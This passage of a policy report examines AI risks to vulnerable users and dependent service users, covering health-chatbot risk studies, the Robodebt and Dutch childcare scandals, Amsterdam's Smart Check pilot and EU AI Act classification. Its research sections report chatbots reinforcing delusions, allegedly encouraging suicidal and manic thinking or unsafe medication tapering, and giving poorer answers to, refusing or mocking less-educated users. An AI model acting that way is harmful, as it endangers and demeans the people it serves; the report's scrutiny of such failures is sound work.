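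The team also tested the models through the interface that software developers use. The consumer versions add their own instructions, filters and memory of past chats, which might make the results better or worse.

### Evidence from real users

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) is the closest real-world check on *Safe for Whom?*. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. A Gemini model scored these conversations on the scale from *Safe for Whom?*, and the researchers counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less. Between 21% and 26% were high-risk, depending on the country.

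For 5,657 conversations, the judge could also consider what the person had revealed in earlier chats. This raised the share rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points in every country, for example from 29% to 44% in India. About a quarter of the conversations rated acceptable without this context became high-risk, while at most a tenth of the high-risk ones became acceptable. Ratings changed most for fitness advice, where the high-risk share rose from 28–38% to 55–68%, because fasting and heavy lifting are fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or recent surgery.

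This study supports the earlier finding with real questions and medical histories. It isn't fully independent, since it uses the same scale and another automated judge. It also measures risk, not what happened to anyone afterwards. The participants were paid online workers, who may use ChatGPT more and understand it better than other people.

It also conflicts with SIM-VAIL on whether newer models are safer. Judged without context, the high-risk share rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria, but that result is based on few conversations. Both studies may be right, since SIM-VAIL tested mental health crises, which companies have paid a lot of attention to, while most of the donated chats were about symptoms, conditions and general health. Newer models may also refuse less often, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest,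 and people may have started to ask harder questions.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) gives an estimate in line with that, a million chats a week. Such figures show how many people are exposed, but not how well the chatbot responded or whether these people would have been worse off without it.

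Hospital records come closer to showing harm. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the cases that staff linked to chatbots involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. That fits the loop described above, because a first-episode patient may not yet know that their thinking has changed. But becoming psychotic may also lead people to turn to chatbots, and a count of cases cannot separate the two explanations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports on an analysis of chat logs from delusional users, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced their beliefs. Because those users were already delusional, the logs are weak evidence of how often a typical conversation goes wrong.

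A trial could show whether chatbots cause harm, but no ethics committee would let researchers assign people with psychosis to a chatbot that might make them worse. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite this kind of problem as a reason to use simulations.

The court cases are growing quickly. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In October, eight US state attorneys general sued the company separately, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Some of the private claims resemble the experiments:

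- A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before a suicide attempt, according to Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*. Mania was among the worst conditions in SIM-VAIL.
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

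These are allegations, and the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* explains. The number of lawsuits can't be used to work out a rate of harm, because most people who are harmed never sue and some who do will be wrong about the cause. The cases are more useful as a list of failures to test for.

Monitoring may not catch problems in time to help vulnerable users. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Products made for a vulnerable group can also fail. Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media reached that judgment after its tests found failures in five areas.

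### Do some people get poorer answers?

In the studies so far, the chatbot mostly gave similar advice to people in different situations, whether or not they were vulnerable. Other studies examine whether a model's answers get worse when it has or can infer information about the user.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions preceded by a short description of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the user was described as having little education or as a non-native English speaker. On science questions the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's was not statistically significant. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time for users described as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when there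 was no description. Some of the refusals mocked the user's way of speaking.

Those models are now old, and few people begin a question with a short biography. The researchers acknowledged that the setup was unusual and that their descriptions risked being caricatures. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) signalled users' age, gender or ethnicity to seven models in six ways, including names, direct statements and past conversations. The differences between groups depended on which signal was used, and direct statements produced stronger bias than subtler cues. The 2024 experiment used direct statements, so it may have exaggerated the bias that ordinary users experienced.

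Newer studies of language have mixed results. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave the translations to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Spelling mistakes in the requests hardly ever carried over into the replies. But the replies' overall quality, scored out of 5, fell by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each one-point drop in fluency on a four-point scale for a given aspect of writing. Going from the worst to the best on one aspect would therefore raise quality by 0.12 to 0.42 points, compared with about 0.21 for using a model ten times larger.

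How fully the request developed its ideas had one of the larger effects. A human helper would also give a weaker answer to a vaguer request, so this isn't simply prejudice against non-native speakers. The user is still at a disadvantage, though it may shrink after a few follow-up questions, which the study did not test.

By contrast, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found no significant difference between Persian and English versions of 433 questions across four models, though a moderate advantage in English remained possible for Grok 4. Each model still got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other, so a person could get a wrong answer because of the language they chose. The exam questions were also carefully written, so the result may not apply to a worried message typed on a phone.

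Income and disability also affect how well AI systems serve users, though the effect varies by model. *SocioEval* (2026) measured bias about social class in 13 models and found rates from 0.4% to 34%. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates but often refused to answer, which doesn't help the user much. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that all four models it tested gave students from richer families more complex explanations than students from poorer ones. Disabled students also usually got simpler explanations. Simpler explanations may help some students, but family income doesn't reliably show which students need them.

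### What this means for the tier

An assessor who ignores who is asking can get the average roughly right and still choose the wrong tier. GPT-5's finance answers scored 5.0 when the judge knew nothing about the client. Suppose a bank's wealthy customers are 60% low, 30% medium and 10% high vulnerability. Using the unrounded scores, the average with profiles is:

(0.6 × 5.76) + (0.3 × 4.90) + (0.1 × 3.22) = 5.25

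Now suppose a debt charity runs the same chatbot, and its clients are 10% low, 30% medium and 60% high vulnerability:

(0.1 × 5.76) + (0.3 × 4.90) + (0.6 × 3.22) = 3.98

The test without profiles gives both organisations a score of 5.0, which would put them in the same tier. That score is slightly too low for the bank on average, although a tenth of its customers would get 3.2. It is about a point too high for the charity. I have assumed the shares for illustration, and if the judge is biased against high-vulnerability clients, the true difference is smaller.

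This suggests testing the deployment with invented profiles that resemble its likely users and reporting the scores by group. Such testing takes fairly little work, since Kempermann and colleagues needed only nine profiles per theme, and it avoids the privacy problems of collecting real users' details. How much weight to give the worst-off group and how to respond to a low score are separate decisions. Restricting the chatbot for everyone would take useful advice away from the people it serves well.

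The right test also depends on the service. A companion app needs to be tested with simulated ten-message conversations, but a chatbot that answers occasional questions about bills probably doesn't. Both need retesting when the provider replaces the underlying model, because the ChatGPT histories show that a newer version can be riskier for the same kinds of question.

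## What changes when people cannot refuse the service?

The debt charity's clients can ignore a poor answer from the chatbot and ring another charity, but someone whose benefits office uses faulty software has no other office to try. This affects how long a fault lasts and who has to fix it, even if the software is no worse.

Sometimes people cannot refuse a service because the law compels them to use it. A taxpayer has to file a return, and a parent under investigation by child protection staff has to deal with them. Refusing brings a penalty, and if the service has made a mistake, the penalty often comes from the same body that made the mistake.

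A service may also have only one provider. A housing association tenant is allowed to live elsewhere, but can't ask another landlord to fix a broken boiler. Customers of a regional water monopoly can't switch suppliers either.

People may also be unable to refuse a service because they need what it provides. A household can choose between energy suppliers and a worker can close a bank account, but few people can do without heating or a way to receive wages. Competition still helps, because a single supplier can lose customers. It helps less if most suppliers have bought the same chatbot, or if debt prevents a customer from switching.

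People who claim state benefits often need them badly and have no other provider. They can legally withdraw a claim at any time, but may then be unable to pay the rent. A legal right to refuse is weak evidence that people can refuse in practice, and the EU AI Act's criteria for high-risk uses therefore include practical as well as legal obstacles to opting out.

### Why errors last longer

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whom an organisation serves badly can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit hurts a firm even if customers leave without giving a reason, since managers see sales fall and have to find out why. Managers learn more from voice, but customers have to do the work of explaining the problem.

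Without exit, that signal disappears, and some errors even save the provider money, such as a benefit wrongly stopped. Correction then depends on voice. A claimant has to notice the mistake, work out which rule it broke, describe it clearly and keep going when the first reply is a standard letter. Illness, poor literacy or fear of losing the next payment makes each step harder. A rough formula shows the effect:

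total harm = people affected × harm per person per month × months until somebody fixes the fault

A fault that costs 1,000 people £10 a month does £20,000 of damage in two months and £480,000 in four years. Being unable to leave a service mainly increases the number of months people are harmed, whereas vulnerability mainly increases the harm per month. A grid of likelihood and severity does not account for duration.

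Hirschman argued that complaints can grow stronger when people cannot leave a service, because articulate customers who would have left have to stay and complain. Wealthy households drink the same tap water as their poorer neighbours and will protest if it turns brown. Means-tested benefits have no wealthy users, so claimants get little of this help.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits that it believed it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the public inquiry that followed. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". Officials took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Entitlement depended on actual fortnightly earnings, so the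 method failed for anyone whose earnings varied.

Take a student who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then stops work and claims benefit for 13 fortnights. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. On the averaged figure, the student's entitlement in each of those fortnights is:

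600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 175

The calculation shows an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight and a debt of A$5,525, but the true debt is zero. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who examined the method for the inquiry, explains that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially badly affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

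The department then left it to the recipient to prove the figure wrong, which could mean finding payslips several years old. If the recipient didn't reply, the average stood. Some people could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Staff were supposed to exclude people with certain "vulnerability indicators" or give them more help, but they applied the indicators inconsistently, and the indicators often lapsed from people's records. Because the department was reopening past years, people could get a letter even after they had left the benefit and found a job.

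*Accountability and justice*, a paper arguing for an inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government, often through private debt collectors, pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The government that later set up the inquiry put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

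According to the summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases during that time, but each ruling settled only one person's debt. A test case that Victoria Legal Aid brought in the Federal Court ended the practice. In 2020, the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging.

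Compensation took much longer. In June 2026, a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, as reported in SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). By then, a scheme meant to recover money had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Refunds cannot make up for the harm to people who, SBS News also reports, went without food or died by suicide as a result of the scheme.

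### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare and reclaims it if they were not entitled to it. Officials used an algorithm to build risk profiles meant to help them spot fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The practice became public in 2019, and the whole government resigned in 2021.

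As in Australia, the burden of proof fell on the people accused. The state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, describes how the government now recognises a wronged parent in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament. Assessors consider whether officials at the time:

- stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case
- demanded too wide a range of documents
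- ran a "zero tolerance" investigation
- failed to ask again when information was missing
- refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity

For years, officials also reclaimed a full year's benefit when a parent could not account for a small part of the costs. The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted that reading of the law until October 2019, so before then a parent could follow every step of an appeal correctly and still lose.

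By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, with an average award of about €40,400 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). The government told the senate in a written reply that the total paid had passed €1.7 billion (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

The number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not due. Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete, because old postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent answered. She also refused to reassess everyone, partly to spare parents the uncertainty. The official total is a count of people compensated under deliberately generous rules, so it may be higher than the number of people officials wronged.

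### How much was the software's fault?

A clerk with a calculator who followed the Robodebt rule would have sent the student the same false debt. The policy's mistake was to treat an average as proof, and ministers and officials kept doing so after tribunals had rejected it. Field points out in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that the use of algorithms was not new. Automation added scale, because the department no longer needed staff to check each mismatch before it contacted somebody. A clerk might also have noticed that the student had no earnings in the second half of the year.

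In the Dutch case, software helped select the claims that officials examined. Automation was partly responsible for the unequal selection, but the size of the losses was due to law and policy. A parent picked out by mistake could lose a year's benefit and fall into debt, whereas under milder rules the same parent might have lost only an afternoon looking for receipts. If officials had chosen families at random, the rules would still have ruined some of them, though probably not mostly migrants.

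An assessor who inspected only the software would have missed most of this. Robodebt's calculation was simple enough to do on paper, so a scheme that ranked systems by technical complexity would have put it near the bottom.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to learn from these scandals. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher proportion of cases. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Any application scoring above 0.56 went to the enforcement department, whose staff can demand bank statements or visit people at home.

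The city took most of the precautions experts recommend. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, chose a type of model whose reasoning its staff could follow, and had several outside bodies review it. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

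The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Its feedback led the city to drop some variables, including age. But in March 2022, the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Applicants could not take their claims to another city hall, so the council could object but could not back its objections with the threat that applicants would leave.

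Whether the model was fair depended on how fairness was measured. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the first version and published them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The table compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people among all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
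| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people among those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the false positive share and rate, while Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, reducing one gap tends to widen another. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Developers then reweighted the past cases from people with Western and non-Western nationalities, and the gap between these groups almost disappeared.

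In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. (The register dates this pilot to April–July, and Lighthouse Reports dates it to June–August.) The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. This was the reverse of the first version's bias. The model also sent more people for investigation, and its flags were hardly more accurate than caseworkers' had been.

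Part of the reason is probably that the 0.56 cutoff was too low. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the new bias, which is harder to explain. Some of the reversal could be due to chance, because few people are left in each group once 1,600 applications are split by gender and by whether the flag was wrong.

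Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Some applicants had gone through needless investigations, but for months rather than years. The pilot differed from Robodebt in that the city measured results by group from the start and the politician in charge was willing to act on them. The register entry, last edited in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff.

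Stopping Amsterdam's pilot didn't make the process fair, because applicants went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Pulitzer Center reports that the city has postponed its promised study of the caseworkers' biases several times. The consultant Jiahao Chen asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people. One possible answer is that a single model applies the same bias to every application, while caseworkers differ from one another. But that is a reason to measure bias in both the model and the caseworkers, and Amsterdam has not yet corrected it in either.

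### Don't public services already have appeal rights?

Public bodies often offer better appeal rights than private firms, including free objections and independent tribunals. A shopper misled by a website's chatbot may have nothing comparable. This is a fair reason not to treat every public service as high-risk, and appeals help the people who make them. Of the objections that the Dutch compensation body had formally decided by the end of 2025, it upheld 21% in full and 16% in part.

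A first decision can get many people's cases wrong. According to the same body's figures, about 14,740 parents, a third of all recognised victims, failed an initial check and were recognised only after a fuller assessment, where staff had more time and parents could tell their own story. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after failing the initial check. Some presumably had no claim, but nobody knows how many.

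Dutch law allows people to claim a penalty payment when a public body misses a deadline. This partly makes up for their being unable to leave, because delay costs the body money. In a ruling on 3 June 2026, however, the Council of State concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive in the compensation scheme. Palmen accepted that the system could not cope with the number of parents and had therefore not complied with the law. She had already started moving parents out of the queue for one committee, which would have needed another ten to twenty years to deal with them all. 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026) reports that by October, the government's target of making every eligible parent a final offer by the end of 2027 was under pressure.

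No algorithm caused the delays in this case. Parents in the main assessment have a personal case handler, and on average they rate that contact well. But even a body with sympathetic staff can be slow when the people waiting have nowhere else to go. An appeal right is therefore weak evidence that a system needs less oversight, unless the operator can show that people use it and that a successful appeal changes the rule for everyone else. In Australia, one legal aid organisation's test case did more to change the rule than the many individual wins.

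### Take-up and opt-outs

Automation can also help people who would otherwise miss out. Digital rights campaigner Hans de Zwart, a critic of Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but have not applied. The British government already matches records in a similar way, so most eligible households in England and Wales get the Warm Home Discount, a reduction in energy bills, without applying. People who are ill or struggle with forms probably gain most.

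Such a system deserves lighter oversight than Smart Check, even if it uses the same data, because the agency loses some money when software wrongly offers somebody help, whereas a claimant who is wrongly accused has to sort out the mistake. However, the Dutch scandal began with a benefit that was easy to get, and the trouble came when officials demanded the money back. Automatic payments are safe only if the agency, not the recipient, bears the cost of any errors. People the software misses are also unlikely to complain, since they don't know that anyone was looking for them.

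Opt-outs can also hide faults, because the people who leave may be the ones most likely to complain. Suppose a benefits office lets claimants choose a human caseworker instead of the software. Of its 1,000 claimants, 200 are confident and 800 are not, and the software wrongs 10% of each group. If 30% of the confident claimants complain when wronged, and 3% of the others do, the office gets about eight complaints (6 + 2.4). If all the confident claimants then opt out, the number of people wronged falls only from 100 to 80, but the number of complaints falls to two or three. Hirschman made the same point about organisations whose most demanding customers can leave.

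I made up these numbers. An opt-out is still worth having for the 200 people who use it, but what happens to the other 800 depends on the default. When the Dutch government moved parents out of the slow queue, it asked them to choose between two faster routes. It planned to assign those who had not chosen by September 2026 to one of the two, and they would still be able to switch. This protects people who never open the letter better than an opt-out they have to request.

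### Vulnerability without dependence, and the reverse

Being unable to refuse a service and being vulnerable are still separate problems, as they were for the well-off water customer and the online shopper with dementia. A tax lawyer whose refund the tax authority's software miscalculates cannot choose another authority, but she can find the error, cite the right rule and wait for the money. Robodebt also affected people who were not obviously vulnerable. The overview of the inquiry's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), notes that many citizens need income support at some point, some of them while they study or look for work.

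Unlike the lawyer, the 17-year-old recovering from anorexia can close the chatbot, but that doesn't protect her, because its advice looks sensible and she has no reason to leave. She needs a better answer, while the lawyer needs a quick and independent way to get a decision corrected.

For someone too ill to answer a Robodebt letter, decisions about oversight needed to account for both the illness and the lack of an exit. If illness doubles the monthly harm from an error and the lack of an exit makes the error last three times as long, the total harm is six times as great.

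## How do current rules count vulnerability and dependence?

The European Union, Canada, the United States and the UK's financial regulator all take some account of people who are easier to harm or who can't refuse a service, but at different stages, and they leave the judgement to different people. None of the main schemes multiplies vulnerability by dependence.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who decides the class | How vulnerability counts | How being unable to refuse counts |
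|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems sold or used in the EU | The provider, using a list that lawmakers wrote | Exploiting it is banned; otherwise it matters mostly after the class is fixed | As a criterion for changing the list |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Automated decisions by federal departments | The department, by questionnaire | One yes-or-no question | Mostly through the scheme's scope |
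| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | AI that federal agencies use | The agency | Not in the definition | Through a list of services |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | Financial firms | Nobody, as there are no AI classes | It raises the care a firm must take | Through rules against barriers to leaving |

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, a copy of the amended Article 6. It can be part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as some medical devices, or its use can be listed in Annex III of the Act. Software that handles benefits, loans or customer enquiries can normally qualify only through Annex III.

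The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the second route works. Annex III has eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services, and only certain uses within each area are high-risk. The essential services area has four:

- deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services, and granting, cutting or reclaiming them
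- judging whether a person is creditworthy
- assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance
- sorting emergency calls and sending help

Few people can do without these services, so lawmakers clearly had dependence in mind. But a provider classifying a system only has to check whether the system's intended purpose is on the list, not whether people can refuse the system. The software that picks benefit claims for investigation is probably covered, since it helps to evaluate eligibility.

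The list leaves out some systems from earlier sections. An energy supplier's arrears chatbot is not on it, although few households can do without heating. The critical infrastructure area covers gas, heating and electricity, but only for AI that works as a safety component in supplying them. The debt charity's chatbot is not on the list because it gives advice without judging anyone's creditworthiness, and the 15-year-old's companion chatbot is not on it either. For these three systems, the Act would require little more than telling people they are talking to a machine.

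Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act altogether, however large the debts, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. Robodebt's program divided annual income by 26, a fixed rule that involves no inference.

The provider also has to classify the system before selling it, when it may not know who the users will be. A company that sells the same advice chatbot to a private bank and a debt charity makes one classification for both. The charity knows how vulnerable its clients are, but it normally has no say in the classification. But a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it uses a system for a high-risk purpose the provider did not intend, such as assessing benefit claims with a general chatbot. The original provider then has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should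 turn its system into a high-risk one.

A fixed list has the advantages that providers know in advance what the law requires and nobody has to collect details of users' health or income to classify a system. The Commission's draft also closes some obvious loopholes. A provider can't avoid classification by splitting a scoring system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would classify the combination. A private contractor that assesses claims for a public authority counts as acting on the authority's behalf.

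### Changing the list

Article 7 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*) includes inability to refuse and vulnerability among the criteria for changing Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add a use if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, and the Act gives them no weights. Criterion (g) is how far people depend on the outcome, in particular because "it is not reasonably possible to opt-out". Criterion (h) is how far people are in a weak or vulnerable position relative to the deployer.

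Several other criteria bear on the same problem. One is whether the harm could fall disproportionately on a particular group. Another is how reversible the outcome is, and the Commission may never treat damage to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. A third is whether existing EU law already provides effective redress, other than claims for damages. A formal right of appeal is not necessarily effective redress, since the Dutch parents could use theirs correctly and still lose.

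The arrears chatbot would be a reasonable candidate for the list. Energy supply is arguably an essential private service, so it fits one of the eight areas. Customers in debt depend on the outcome and know less than the supplier, and the harm from a winter without heating cannot be undone. The Commission would still have to show that the risk was as great as that of credit scoring. That is harder to argue for a chatbot that only explains bills than for one that can refuse a repayment plan.

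The companion chatbot is a worse fit because it falls outside the eight areas unless it also does something like recognising emotions from a user's face or voice. The Commission could not add it under Article 7, however vulnerable its users are, so lawmakers would have to change the Act. The procedure therefore suits dependence on essential services better than vulnerability in everyday products.

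It is also unclear when the Commission can start using these criteria. Article 7 is in a part of the Act that applies from 2 December 2027, but another article gives the Commission the power to adopt such changes from August 2024.

The Commission must review the high-risk list and the list of banned practices every year. It missed the first deadline, in August 2025, according to *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It published the review by early June 2026 as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*.

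In July, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amended the Act by adopting the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had told a member of Parliament that the Act's existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. The Omnibus bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For systems not designed for this, the ban on selling them applies only where such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble identifies women and children as most at risk. The Omnibus added no uses to Annex III.

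### How a provider can take its system off the list

A system with a use in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk class. Under Article 6(3), this is possible if the provider intends it to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders
- improve work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
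- prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant law

The exemption is never available if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their health, finances or reliability. Amsterdam's Smart Check scored applicants partly on their assets and previous benefits, which looks like profiling, so the city could not have used an exemption. The fact that a member of staff checked each flag would not have helped, because the Commission explains in its draft that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. A provider can use the type of human involvement as evidence that a task is only preparatory, but cannot leave the class just by adding a human reviewer.

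The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to any national authority that asks. The Omnibus shortened the database entry, which no longer has to include a summary of the reasoning. A charity that helps benefit claimants can see that a provider has claimed an exemption, but will find it harder to judge whether the claim is justified.

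Vulnerability plays no direct part in deciding whether a system is exempt. Under the Commission's draft, a system that meets one of the four conditions may count as posing no significant risk even if some risks remain, and nobody assesses those risks separately. But the Commission requires providers to read the conditions narrowly, and an exempt system must not materially influence the decision it is used for.

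One of the Commission's examples shows how this could go wrong. The Commission suggests that software that detects incomplete forms and sends them back to the applicant could qualify as a narrow procedural task. A returned form is a nuisance for most people, but someone who reads poorly or is seriously ill could go weeks without money, or get no benefit at all if they give up. The exemption would probably still be legally correct, because the software would not have judged the claim. A worst-group score, computed for the people who fare worst, would make the risk look much higher.

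### What the EU requires once the class is fixed

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to consider under-18s and other vulnerable groups, but only for systems already classified as high-risk. A provider that found a serious risk to disabled claimants would have to reduce it, but the system would stay in the same class. This order matters most for systems outside the high-risk class, because the duty doesn't apply to their providers.

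Some deployers have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They have to describe the groups the system is likely to affect and the harm it could do them, which draws on what they know about those groups. A benefits office, for example, knows far more about its claimants than a software company does. In November, the Commission published a draft template for the assessment and asked for comments by 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to the authority that supervises AI products.

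A few provisions apply regardless of a system's risk class. Providers and deployers must help their staff learn about AI, taking into account the people the system will be used on. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, but the Omnibus says they need not guarantee any particular level. The Omnibus also allows providers and deployers of lower-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias. They can do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the records afterwards. A firm could use such data to find out whether ill customers get worse answers, but it is not required to check.

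Only the ban on exploitation in Article 5(1)(b) makes a system's risk class depend on users' vulnerability. The Omnibus did not change this provision. The ban covers chatbots that Annex III misses, so it could protect the 15-year-old if a companion app exploited their age. It would not protect them if the app caused harm without exploiting a vulnerability, for instance by giving unsuitable diet advice.

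### When the EU rules apply

The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. Its preamble attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, along with the other original bans |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material |
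| 2 December 2027 | The rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, including the duties on vulnerable groups and the rights assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | The high-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The last row matters for people on benefits. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, the provider and the authority must comply by August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. So a benefits office that installs new claims software in November 2027 could run it for nearly three years without the high-risk duties. An older credit-scoring system has no such deadline and could remain exempt for as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Data protection and discrimination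 law still apply in the meantime.

Further delay is possible but would need another change in the law. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Firms can comply without a standard, but following one gives them a legal presumption of compliance.

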